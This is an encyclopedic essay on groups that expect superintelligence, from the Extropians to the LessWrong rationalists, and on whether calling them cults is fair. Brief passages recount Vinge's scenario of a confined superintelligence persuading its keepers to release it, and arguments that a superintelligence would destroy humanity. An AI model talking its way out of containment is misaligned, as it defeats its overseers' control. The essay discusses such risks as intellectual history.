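# Superintelligence Believers and Their Critics: Communities, the Charge of Cultism, and the Reception of AI Safety

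## What superintelligence, transhumanism and "cult" mean

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Since the late 1980s, several communities have formed around the expectation that technology will produce such minds. Some organise to hasten their creation, some to prevent it, and a few worship the machine they expect. Critics have called many of these groups cults or religions. Judging that charge requires some terms from computing and the study of religion.

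### The machines people expect

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person, which is a lower standard than superintelligence. The singularity is a predicted point after which machine intelligence changes the world too fast or too deeply for people to foresee. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and human intelligence. The evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). People often hold these ideas together, but they can accept one without the others. For example, a transhumanist may care only about living longer, and someone who expects superintelligence may dread it.

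The usual reason for thinking that superintelligence would follow soon after AGI is an argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Suppose people build a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
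3. Those machines are better designers still, and the cycle repeats.
4. Machine intelligence then runs far ahead of the human kind, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

Good was hopeful about this. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, and that human survival depended on building one early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

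Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the argument its modern name, the singularity, and a more pessimistic tone. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the human era would end shortly after technology created greater-than-human intelligence. He saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. John von Neumann had spoken of a "singularity" decades earlier, but he seems to have meant the acceleration of ordinary progress. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave those dates because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising it within thirty years for the past three decades.

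Unlike Good, he did not trust the machine to be docile. He thought that a confined machine that thought a million times faster than the people holding it would eventually persuade them to release it. Built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour machines without them. He expected competition to defeat laws against the technology too, since anyone who ignored them would gain an economic or military advantage.

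The argument holds only if its first and third steps do. On the first, Vinge himself cited the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, who doubted that machines could think at all, and researchers who suspected that a single neuron computes far more than most people assumed. Good's reasoning does not establish the third step, because a smarter designer may still make slower progress if each improvement in design is harder to find than the last. Vinge allowed for a similar possibility, in which hardware would level off because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and no runaway would follow.

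People respond to the prospect of superintelligence in broadly three ways. Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible with little or no regulation, and Religion News Service gives their slogan as "let it rip". Others fear extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the web forum LessWrong, argues that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. A third camp thinks the prospect is overblown. In Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025), Isaac Barnes May, a legal scholar and historian of religion, complains that talk of machine gods and devils distracts from pollution, lost jobs and the low-paid workers who sort disturbing content for AI companies. Many people who fear AI expect it to be far more transformative than some enthusiasts do. Ozy Brennan, a writer from the rationalist community that grew around LessWrong, told Religion News Service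 that the investor Marc Andreessen, a prominent enthusiast, expects AI to be transformative in the way the internet was.

### What scholars do with the word "cult"

The Latin *cultus* meant worship, and historians still write about the cult of the Virgin Mary without intending an insult. Harvey's *Abuse in New Religious Movements* traces the newer, hostile sense to Protestant critics who, from the mid-nineteenth century, attacked Mormons, Spiritualists and others as heretics. In the 1930s sociologists adopted the word for small, loosely organised groups with private beliefs. In the 1960s young Westerners began joining new movements in large numbers, which alarmed their families, the churches and the press. The deaths of more than 900 members of Jim Jones's People's Temple in Guyana in 1978 became the best-known example of what they feared.

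By the 1980s academics were divided over cults. Scholars of "cultic studies", many of them close to psychology and counselling, relied on the testimony of former members and on checklists of control techniques, which drew largely on Robert Lifton's 1961 work on the "thought reform" of American prisoners in Korea. Sociologists and historians of religion mostly doubted that brainwashing occurred. They noted how many converts left voluntarily, and they objected to activists who kidnapped members to "deprogram" them. They preferred the term "new religious movement" to "cult".

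The sociologist Eileen Barker gives the best reason for the change. If "cult" means a group that abuses its members, every cult is abusive by definition, and nobody can investigate whether a particular one is. Barker (2014), in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*, therefore defines a new religious movement neutrally, as one whose members are mostly first-generation converts. She lists traits worth looking for in such groups: zeal, a membership unlike the general population (in the 1970s it was disproportionately young, well-educated, white and middle-class), a charismatic leader accountable to nobody, a sharp line between "them" and "us", suspicion from outsiders, and rapid change. But she insists that no activity is typical of new movements but not of old ones.

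Defenders of the word "cult" value it because it serves as a warning. Rosedale and Langone (2015), then the president and executive director of the International Cultic Studies Association, admitted that they had never felt comfortable with the word but kept it because no other served their work as well. Harvey cites the scholar Dubrow-Marshall, who would apply it to street gangs and terrorist organisations as readily as to religious groups. The disagreement has practical stakes. When an inquiry in the Australian state of Victoria adopted a definition that Langone had helped to write, Thompson and Doherty (2025) told it that the definition was "old and deeply problematic".

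Some people use "high-demand group" as an alternative to "cult". Dean Kelley used the phrase "high demand movements" in a 1972 book on why conservative churches were growing, and by 1979 anti-cult campaigners had adopted it as a more persuasive substitute for "cult". Laycock (2024), in *A Cult by Any Other Name*, finds that the two terms have become synonyms in the literature and warns that the newer one can hide the old prejudice behind an air of expertise. The warning is fair when the label is used loosely, but the term is more useful when the speaker names the demands. A high-demand group claims a large share of its members' time, money, relationships and beliefs, and an observer can check each of those. CREST's *Twist*, an article from a British centre for security research, instead defines such groups as "socially closed and doctrinally authoritarian". Under either definition, groups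 can have these features to different degrees, and Harvey notes that scholars of new religions find them in some groups some of the time, including mainstream ones.

The sociologist Colin Campbell was more interested in where such groups come from. In 1972 he coined the term "cultic milieu" for all of a society's unorthodox beliefs, together with the people, institutions and media that carry them. His entry *Cult* in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society lists the occult, faith healing, lost civilisations and alien intelligences as parts of the milieu, and calls it the point where "deviant science meets deviant religion". Magazines, lectures and informal meetings hold it together, as does a habit of seeking, in which people move from one doctrine to the next and regard each move as progress. In a passage that Lewis (2013) quotes, Campbell argued that individual cults are mostly short-lived,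 while the milieu is a constant feature of society and may be the better thing to study. The idea obviously applies to people who expect superintelligence, since, as May notes, their groups share members, funders and history. Applying it carries the risk of holding one group responsible for what another does, which a shared milieu does not justify.

### When Prophecy Fails

Much of what people believe about how groups cope when a great event they expect does not come is drawn from one book, *When Prophecy Fails*. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago area, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

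*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that no saucer came, that Martin then received a message saying the group had spread so much light that the flood was called off, and that members who had avoided publicity began to seek out the press. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that the facts contradict. A committed believer can ease it by persuading other people. The psychologists applied the idea to the Millerites, who had expected Christ's return in 1844, and hinted that it might explain the first Christians.

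In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that the original book's central claims are false. Martin's group had recruited all along. Her follower Charles Laughead, a physician, had sent an announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers, and at least one magazine printed it. Members planned a book and tried hard to persuade teenage visitors. After the predicted date passed, the group dissolved. Martin told a flying saucer magazine that she had not expected the spacemen to pick her up physically, and the twenty-four volumes of her later teachings neither defend nor describe the prediction.

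The observers had also interfered. Martin's followers revered one of them, Riecken, as "Brother Henry". On the decisive night he mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out, then returned and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin then wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer faked messages from space.

Kelly is most convincing on the earlier recruiting and the interference, because the evidence comes from the researchers' own notes. The claim that members simply stopped believing is weaker. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian formally recanted, and grants that members held on to the new message for some days. Martin and the Laugheads went on studying supposed messages from aliens for years. Kelly does not count this, since Festinger's theory concerned the specific prophecy, but it is relevant to whether a failed date weakens a whole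 worldview.

Later fieldwork gives little support to Festinger's claim that believers recruit harder after a prediction fails. Studies of a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, found no surge in preaching, and most found a decline. Scholars disagree more about whether such groups survive. Melton argued in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) that times of testing tend to strengthen religious groups. Kelly replies that two of Melton's five examples fell apart at once, one lost many members and one is impossible to verify, and that surviving groups are easier to study. Barker describes several ways groups cope, such as recalculating the date or declaring that the event took place in the spirit world. None of this supports a general rule that a missed date makes believers more fervent. If a group expects superintelligence by a certain year and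 it doesn't arrive, the group might recruit harder, revise its forecast, or break up.

### Three questions inside one accusation

LSE's *The C Word* (2024), a blog post from the London School of Economics, suggests that anyone who hears a group called a cult should ask what the speaker means. Inform's *When is a Group a Cult?* gives a similar reason for avoiding the label altogether: it often reveals more about the speaker than about the group. (Inform is the British charity that Barker founded to provide information on minority religions.) In arguments about superintelligence the speaker usually has one or more of these questions in mind:

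- Does the group harm or control its members?
- Does it do the work of a religion?
- Are its beliefs false?

Barker distinguishes anti-cult activists, who attack what a movement does, from counter-cult activists, who attack what it believes. Testimony from members and leavers, financial records and court cases can help establish whether a movement does harm, but not whether its beliefs are true, such as that a flood is coming or that a machine could design its successor.

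Whether something functions as a religion depends on the definition of religion, and scholars don't agree on one. May borrows a definition from American law. In *Malnak v. Yogi*, a 1979 case about Transcendental Meditation, Judge Arlin Adams asked whether a belief system addresses ultimate concerns, whether it is comprehensive, and whether it has outward signs such as ritual or clergy. May thinks that rationalism and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, meet the test. He has the most trouble showing that they have the outward signs. He cites the pledge many effective altruists take to give away a tenth of their income, which he compares to a tithe. For the other two criteria, he relies heavily on the idea that the universe is a computer simulation, a belief he attributes to many effective altruists without giving figures.

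Epstein argues in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that the likeness arises because people evolved religious patterns to manage anxiety about death and the future, and technologists are reusing them. This may well explain why the beliefs appeal, but it doesn't settle whether they are true, because a forecast can comfort or terrify people and still be accurate.

Martin's circle shows that the answers can differ. Its prophecy was false, and the group served many of the functions of a religion, promising the faithful rescue and relaying messages from a being who claimed to be Jesus. Yet it had little hold over most of the people who came to its meetings. One new follower went out for a drink with her boyfriend and never came back. Conversely, a commune that took its members' wages and cut them off from their families would be a high-demand group even if its only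 doctrine were true and secular, such as that smoking causes cancer.

### Comparing one group with another

Four further questions make it possible to compare groups as different as a mailing list and a church: what members expect to happen, who holds authority, what members must give, and what could prove them wrong. Barker's advice to distinguish the movement from its leader and its ordinary members applies especially to authority and sacrifice, because a leader may demand things that few members deliver.

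Members of Martin's circle expected a flood and a rescue. Authority lay with Martin and the voices she reported, and for a time with a psychologist in disguise. Most followers gave little, though Laughead lost his job for promoting her teachings. The group's prediction had a set date, and it failed when that date passed. Vinge's essay had readers rather than members, so only the questions about expectation and disproof apply to it. He said that a levelling-off in hardware before any machine surpassed human intelligence would count against him, and he gave a range of dates ending in 2030.

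## The Extropians and the first singularitarians

In the late summer of 1988, Max O'Connor and Tom Bell, two graduate students at the University of Southern California who became known in the movement as Max More and T. O. Morrow, published fifty copies of a magazine called *Extropy*. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes the first issue as a wild mix of science fiction and real speculation about longer lives, machine intelligence, space travel and "uploading", the copying of a mind into a computer. The editors used "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of physical systems to run down. Readers who took up the idea called themselves Extropians.

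### The Extropy Institute and its members

More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute in 1990 and opened an email list the next year, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. More wrote down the group's beliefs in a document that he kept revising. An early version had five principles, with initials spelling BEST DO IT SO: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order is the idea that markets and similar systems organise themselves without anyone in charge. The third version, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), called Extropianism one "brand" of transhumanism.

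The group was small, with about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on its mailing list, according to *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan's (1995) report for the British newspaper the *Observer*. The Institute was an upstairs room in More's apartment and barely covered its costs. Members greeted each other with "Upward and Outward!" and a handshake that ended with both arms in the air. Several had taken hopeful new names. Romana Machado, who tested software at Apple, had moved into a house called the Exclave with two other Extropians to make one another more productive.

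The *Observer* introduced all this as the work of a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult", but McClellan's own reporting is milder. He found that More was calm and ready to argue about any doubt, and he noted that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas.

Some Extropians signed up for cryonics, in which a company cools a customer's body, or only the head, to the temperature of liquid nitrogen soon after legal death, in the hope that later technology can repair and revive the person. No one has yet been revived. While studying at Oxford, More became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American provider. Many others came to the movement through cryonics, including Regina Pancake, a maker of film props who signed up after a car crash. Extropians called death "de-animation" and putting off the paperwork "cryocrastination". The last item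 on Machado's list of five ways to fight entropy was getting a cryonics contract.

More told McClellan that the objections to cryonics were irrational, since the alternatives were to rot or to burn. That is a reply to people who find the practice ghastly, but it doesn't address the scientific doubt about whether freezing preserves whatever makes someone the same person.

The list mattered because of its members. The economist Robin Hanson worked out there how people could bet on whether ideas were true, an early form of today's prediction markets. Nick Szabo and Wei Dai each designed a forerunner of Bitcoin. Hal Finney received the first Bitcoin payment in 2009, and Alcor froze his body in 2014. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the case for AI danger to a wide audience. Max More ran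 Alcor for most of the 2010s. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine's seventeen issues, lists four articles by Szabo, two by Finney and two by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

In the magazine's second issue, More reviewed Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), and *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* lists it among ten books that cover the basics. Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion operations a second to match the human retina's detection of edges and motion. He scaled that up to the whole brain by number of neurons and got ten trillion. Then he plotted how much computing a dollar had bought over the previous century, starting with clerks who worked on paper, and extended the line to the brain's level. This gave Extropians a date for when computers would match the brain.

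Moravec had already revised his dates before then. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled thinking in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the necessary computer in ten years. By the end of the 1970s he thought it would take twenty. His third estimate, given in the book, was ten trillion operations in a $10,000 machine by about 2020 or 2030, and it has held up much better than the first two.

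Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, reached similar dates in a similar way, by extending exponential curves in computing. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a person in written conversation. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the singularity in 2045. Moravec made bolder claims about robots in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* and in a 1995 interview archived by Elon University.

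| Forecast | Date given | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: ten trillion operations a second for $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | Came true by 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 1990: a computer beats the best chess players | 2000 | Came true in 1997 |
| Moravec, 1999: person-sized robots with a lizard's cognition do chores | 2010 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 1999: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Chatbots pass short versions |
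| Moravec, 1995: no job that people do better than robots | About 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005: the singularity | 2045 | Open |

The hardware forecasts held up well. A graphics card that sold for $699 in 2020 could perform nearly thirty trillion operations a second. But faster hardware did not by itself produce human-like thought, which none of the supercomputers that had passed ten trillion operations a second by the early 2000s was capable of. Moravec's estimate for the brain was also inexact, and he raised it to a hundred trillion after he began scaling by volume instead of by neuron count. His dates are open to dispute too. MIRI (2021), the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, attributes to him a 1988 forecast of strong AI by about 2010, which is roughly when Moravec expected in *Mind Children* that a $10 million supercomputer would reach the brain's speed.

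Still, Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster machines, and the history of neural networks since then has mostly supported him. Many of his colleagues had rejected this view. His adviser John McCarthy believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview with Moravec, now 77, reports that he thinks AI is broadly on track. He admits that he made one large mistake in expecting programmers to build advanced AI out of modules they understood, when neural networks instead learn their abilities from data. He concludes that people will have even less control over such machines, and he calmly accepts that they will replace us.

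### Yudkowsky's case for building superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky came to the Extropian list as a teenager. The New Statesman (2025) reports that he had found transhumanism through a book by the science writer Ed Regis. He had found the singularity through Vinge, and in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* he recalled reading one sentence of Vinge's in a library book and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. In November 1996, aged seventeen, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web essay whose "Interim Meaning of Life" was to get to the singularity as fast as possible.

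He had an argument for this, which he later reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of the essays he wrote in 2008:

1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, and that possibility drops out of any calculation about what to do.
3. We should therefore act as though life has a meaning, even if we don't know what it is.
4. Philosophers have failed to find it for 2,500 years, so the problem is probably too hard for humans.
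5. A superintelligence could solve it, so we should build one.

If *p* is the probability that life has meaning and *D* is the good that a superintelligence would do in that case, the expected gain from building one is *p* × *D*, because the gain is counted as zero if life has no meaning. But nothing in the five steps rules out a negative *D*. Yudkowsky (1996) addressed this gap in an Extropian thread titled "Singularity-worship", arguing that a sufficiently intelligent being would question all its goals, look for one that justified itself, and so arrive at the true one. It would then be ethical, provided that what it found could override the goals it started with. He added that if human life turned out to have no objective meaning, he did not care whether such beings broke people up for spare atoms.

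"Singularitarian" had meant someone who believed a singularity would come. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) redefined it as someone who thinks greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to create it. Yudkowsky hoped for "Apotheosis", endless growth for every human being, and he argued for haste partly because 150,000 people die every day. He also expected that someone would eventually build either a superintelligence or a superweapon, the latter most likely with nanotechnology, and he thought a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He opposed bans on dangerous technology because he thought they would leave it to rogue states and terrorists.

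On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) published a 403-kilobyte plan for reaching the singularity through open-source AI, with a target date of 2010. That July, he and several collaborators founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta to build the AI.

### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Around 2000 Yudkowsky began to work on how to give an AI good values, as a precaution in case life turned out to be meaningless and a superintelligence had no true morality to discover. He called this Friendly AI, and his book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described a design for it. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he writes that having a backup plan let him begin to doubt his original view gradually, at ten per cent and then twenty, without ever having to say that he had been wrong. Meanwhile he kept his old strategy of starting to code as soon as the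 money arrived.

He places the real break in about late 2002. While writing a science-fiction story, he imagined a physical effect that forced events towards a particular outcome without a mind directing it. He came to see this effect, natural selection, and human intelligence as three examples of what he called an optimisation process, which pushes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. Such a process needs some measure of which outcomes are better, but the measure can be anything. More intelligence makes the process more powerful but does not improve the measure. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he concludes that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, turning everything it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

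He also traced his mistake to the assumption that any mind that worked out what it should do would feel bound to do it. A machine could understand human morality perfectly and have no reason to act on it.

Yudkowsky wrote this account from memory, and he says he can't bear to reread his old writing and isn't sure of the order of events. A reader who remembered the period thought the change had mostly happened about a year earlier. The older documents support the general direction of his account, though. The April 2001 revision of the *Principles* already concedes that Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated". Yudkowsky still believed in an intelligence explosion and still thought superintelligence was the most important thing in the world, but he no longer believed it would be kind. He now thought that the first one built would probably kill everyone unless somebody first solved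 a problem that hardly anyone was working on.

### The comparison with religion

The religious comparison started among the Extropians themselves. In the "Singularity-worship" thread, the list member Hara Ra (1996) observed that replacing "Powers", Yudkowsky's word for superintelligences, with "God" turned the discussion into theology. The best-known version of the joke, "the Rapture for nerds", comes from Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). In some Protestant teaching, the Rapture is when Christ takes believers up to heaven. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former transhumanist who also holds that Extropian ideas continue eugenics, makes the comparison seriously, telling Religion News Service that cryonics is the equivalent of the resurrection.

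Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the Extropians' underlying philosophy. In an editorial for the magazine SPIN, he complained that they could treat an economy as a being equal to a person and equally deserving. In his essay "One Half a Manifesto" (2000), he called the wider outlook "cybernetic totalism". Its adherents, he wrote, believe that people are nothing more than patterns of information, that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant, and that Darwinian evolution explains all creativity. They also expect computers to transform life and matter within a few decades. Lanier feared that an ideology this sweeping could do the kind of harm that Marxism had done. He also raised the practical objection that software was not improving exponentially as hardware was. Programs were growing larger and more fragile, he argued, and nobody knew how to write one that could take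 over the world.

The practical objection has held up poorly because engineers stopped trying to write intelligence by hand and instead trained it from data, which is also the reason Moravec gives for his own mistake. Faster progress in AI does not refute Lanier's separate view of persons.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison systematic in a 2008 article and a 2010 book, both called *Apocalyptic AI*. He argued that ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses share a sense of alienation from a corrupt world, the expectation of a new and perfect one, and the promise of glorified bodies to live in it. He found the same elements in the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil, where biology is the fallen state and uploaded minds live on in machines. Geraci wanted to explain why serious researchers wrote such books, and he did not treat the resemblance as a refutation. Part of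 his explanation was that grand promises attract prestige and funding.

Others have gone further than he did. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) quotes Geraci and describes a six-stage pattern that runs from a soiled world through tribulation to utopia. Thelot concludes that because AI warnings fit this pattern, they are "of less concern in the making of policy". But one of Thelot's examples of the pattern is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. If astronomers found a real asteroid on course for Earth, their warning would also fit most of the stages, and we would still need to judge it by the evidence about the asteroid's orbit.

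The comparison with the Rapture is weaker on the question of who is saved. The Rapture takes believers and leaves everyone else behind, while Yudkowsky's definition of a Singularitarian excluded anyone who wanted a private singularity. A Singularitarian had to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity, including extinction. Thelot replies, in effect, that salvation will go to whoever can pay for it. When McClellan raised a similar worry, More answered that the benefits would trickle down to everyone in the long run, an economic forecast that the Extropians did little to support.

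Secular transhumanists mostly answered that their beliefs rest on evidence. Max More said that nothing he published required new physics, only a willingness to follow an argument further than most people would. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that he came to his views by trying to time his inventions to the market, not by looking for a substitute for religion. Yudkowsky defined the singularity as a natural event that happens when people press buttons, and asked Singularitarians with mystical motives to keep quiet about them. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, was more willing to admit a resemblance to religion. Hughes (2012) began his history of the movement with the ancient human habit of imagining a radically better life.

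Religious transhumanists are not embarrassed by the comparison. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, holds that science and technology are among the means God has ordained for people to reach immortality and resurrection. Christian transhumanists place the Extropians in a history that begins with early theologians. The wiki that hosts their page on *Extropianism* starts its timeline with Justin Martyr, who defended the resurrection of the body in the second century. To them, the likeness suggests that the Extropians had rediscovered something true. The position is coherent, but it persuades only people who already accept the theology.

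### Expectation, authority, cost and disproof

The Extropians expected open-ended progress that would include superintelligence, longer lives, space settlement and free markets, whereas the early Singularitarians expected a single event that would determine everything else.

Authority was weak in both groups. More was president of the Institute and wrote its principles, but when More (1998) split the mailing list in two, he kept the larger half open to "anti-Extropian" members and reserved the other for paying members who were tired of debating the basics. Yudkowsky wrote that neither he nor the Singularity Institute had any authority over other Singularitarians, though he wanted each of them to be committed enough to carry on alone if all the others died. Some members still wanted a creed to live by. When one of them, Elaine Walker, praised an older version of the Extropian principles as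 easy "to remember and to chant", Yudkowsky (2000) recommended his own principles.

Most Extropians gave the movement a subscription fee, their evenings and perhaps the price of a cryonics contract. The members McClellan interviewed held outside jobs, and he reported no pressure on anyone to hand over savings or drop friends. Despite the group's handshakes, nothing in his account makes the Extropians a high-demand group. Yudkowsky devoted his whole working life to the cause, but he did so voluntarily.

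Cryonics can't be disproved within a customer's lifetime, since the failure to revive anyone so far only means a longer wait. Kurzweil and Moravec took more risk of being proved wrong by naming years, and the dates for their largest claims fall between 2029 and 2045. Moravec's household robots did not arrive by 2010, and neither did the singularity that Yudkowsky had planned for that year. Yudkowsky had abandoned his plan long before then because he found a flaw in his reasoning. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, and its board said that the mission was essentially complete.

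## LessWrong and the rationalist community

In 2006 very few people shared Yudkowsky's fear of superintelligence. He decided that people were making more basic errors in reasoning, such as picturing a machine with human motives or dismissing the subject because it sounded like science fiction. So he began to teach reasoning in general, in essays for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of judgement that he shared with Robin Hanson, the economist from the Extropian list. By 2009 he had written hundreds of essays, often one a day, which readers call the Sequences. The people who gathered around them call themselves rationalists, though they have no connection with the philosophical school of that name.

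### The Sequences, the forum and Harry Potter

The Sequences cover probability, quantum physics, evolution, the meaning of words, the foundations of ethics and, at length, AI. In *Rat Traps*, the critic Sheon Han recalls finding them in 2015 and being drawn in by their mix of science and self-mythologising autobiography, though he never joined the community. Ozy Brennan, a member of the community, argues in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* that the essays implicitly promised that anyone who learned this art of thinking could solve their own problems and join a small elite shaping the future of humanity. Brennan thinks the promise was false, because new members found ordinary people whose techniques they could have learned from an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook.

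In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a forum where readers could post their own essays and vote on each other's. Its founders asked users not to mention AGI or the singularity until the end of April that year, so that those topics would not take over, but in the long run they largely did. Nobody could yet test a superintelligence, so the case for fearing one rested on argument, and LessWrong had attracted people who enjoyed following arguments to strange conclusions. They had also just read several hundred essays by Yudkowsky, who thought the danger of superintelligence was the most important conclusion of all.

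Yudkowsky reached a younger audience with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a 660,000-word serial he wrote between 2010 and 2015. In the story, Harry investigates magic scientifically. In the community's 2024 survey, 22 per cent of respondents had found LessWrong through the serial, more than through any other route.

Many of the forum's best writers left to start their own blogs. The most popular was Slate Star Codex, now Astral Codex Ten, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. In the 2016 community survey, 64 per cent of respondents said they read his blog regularly, compared with only 13 per cent for LessWrong. A new team later rebuilt the forum and now runs it as Lightcone Infrastructure.

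### Workshops, houses and a headquarters

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), founded in 2012, tried to turn the essays into skills it could teach in workshops lasting several days. According to Brennan, its staff tested most new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and kept those that seemed to help. The staff sometimes did not clearly separate developing a course, managing employees and giving therapy.

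Members also began to live together. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, aimed to recruit talented young people. One resident, Mike Blume, had arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed. He told Brennan that he got out of bed by reminding himself that the "lightcone", the entire future of the observable universe, depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities. Other residents remembered learning to drive, playing games that tested their confidence in their own answers, and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

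The community's current headquarters is Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley, California, with five buildings and a garden. Lightcone bought it for $16.5 million around 2022, according to The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025). According to a legal complaint, the money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, later convicted of fraud. A court settlement required the return of Bankman-Fried's share. People meet at Lighthaven every Tuesday evening to discuss the Sequences, and bloggers come each spring for a conference.

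Every December, hundreds of rationalists gather in the Bay Area for a Winter Solstice celebration with songs about the history of technology. At the 2024 event, Brennan, the master of ceremonies, told the audience there was every chance humanity would fail to meet the threats it faced, in which case everyone would die.

### What the surveys show

LessWrong's *Surveys* lists the surveys of the community that volunteers have run since the forum's first year. The largest they have published, described in the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, had 3,083 respondents. The 2024 survey had only 279, partly because its organiser did less to publicise it. Neither figure measures the community's size. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* had 5,975 respondents. Of those who answered a question about whether they were rationalists, 13 per cent said they were and another 44 per cent said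 they "sorta" were. These numbers are consistent with a few thousand committed members and many more sympathetic readers.

Respondents to the 2024 LessWrong survey had a median age of 31. About half lived in the United States, 92 per cent were male at birth, 78 per cent were non-Hispanic white, and more than half worked in or studied computing. Nearly four in five were atheists. Liberals (36 per cent) outnumbered libertarians (28 per cent), despite the community's libertarian reputation. Most respondents leaned towards consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its results.

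| Question | Year and number of answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI do the intellectual work of human experts? | 2023, 425 | Median 2030 |
| When will the singularity occur? | 2024, 201 | Median 2040 |
| How likely is a catastrophe that kills at least 90% of humanity before 2100? | 2024, 236 | Median 30% |
| How likely is it that we live in a simulation? | 2024, 219 | Median 15% |
| Do you belong to effective altruism? | 2024, 265 | 26% yes, 31% "sorta" |
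| Have you signed up for cryonics? | 2024, 262 | 5% yes |

The catastrophe question covers war and disease as well as AI. Answers varied widely, with a quarter of respondents giving 10 per cent or less and a quarter giving more than 65 per cent. The respondents were also keen enough to fill in a long questionnaire. More than a quarter of them had written a post that the moderators chose for the front page, surely a far higher share than among readers in general.

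### How rationalists try to think

The community's most visible habit is putting numbers on beliefs. It takes its method from Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

Rationalists use the word "updating" for revising a probability in response to evidence. Suppose a member thinks a claim is 20 per cent likely, or odds of 1 to 4. She then learns something that was twice as likely to happen if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds become 2 to 4, or 33 per cent.

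A single forecast of 30 per cent can't be proved wrong, but a long record of forecasts can be scored. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The evidence that reading the Sequences improves judgement is weak. When the survey's organiser scored 80 people on a handful of questions from 2023, they averaged 0.213, and the 35 who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences averaged 0.212. An analysis of the 2012 survey found less bias among more active members, but careful thinkers may be more likely to join.

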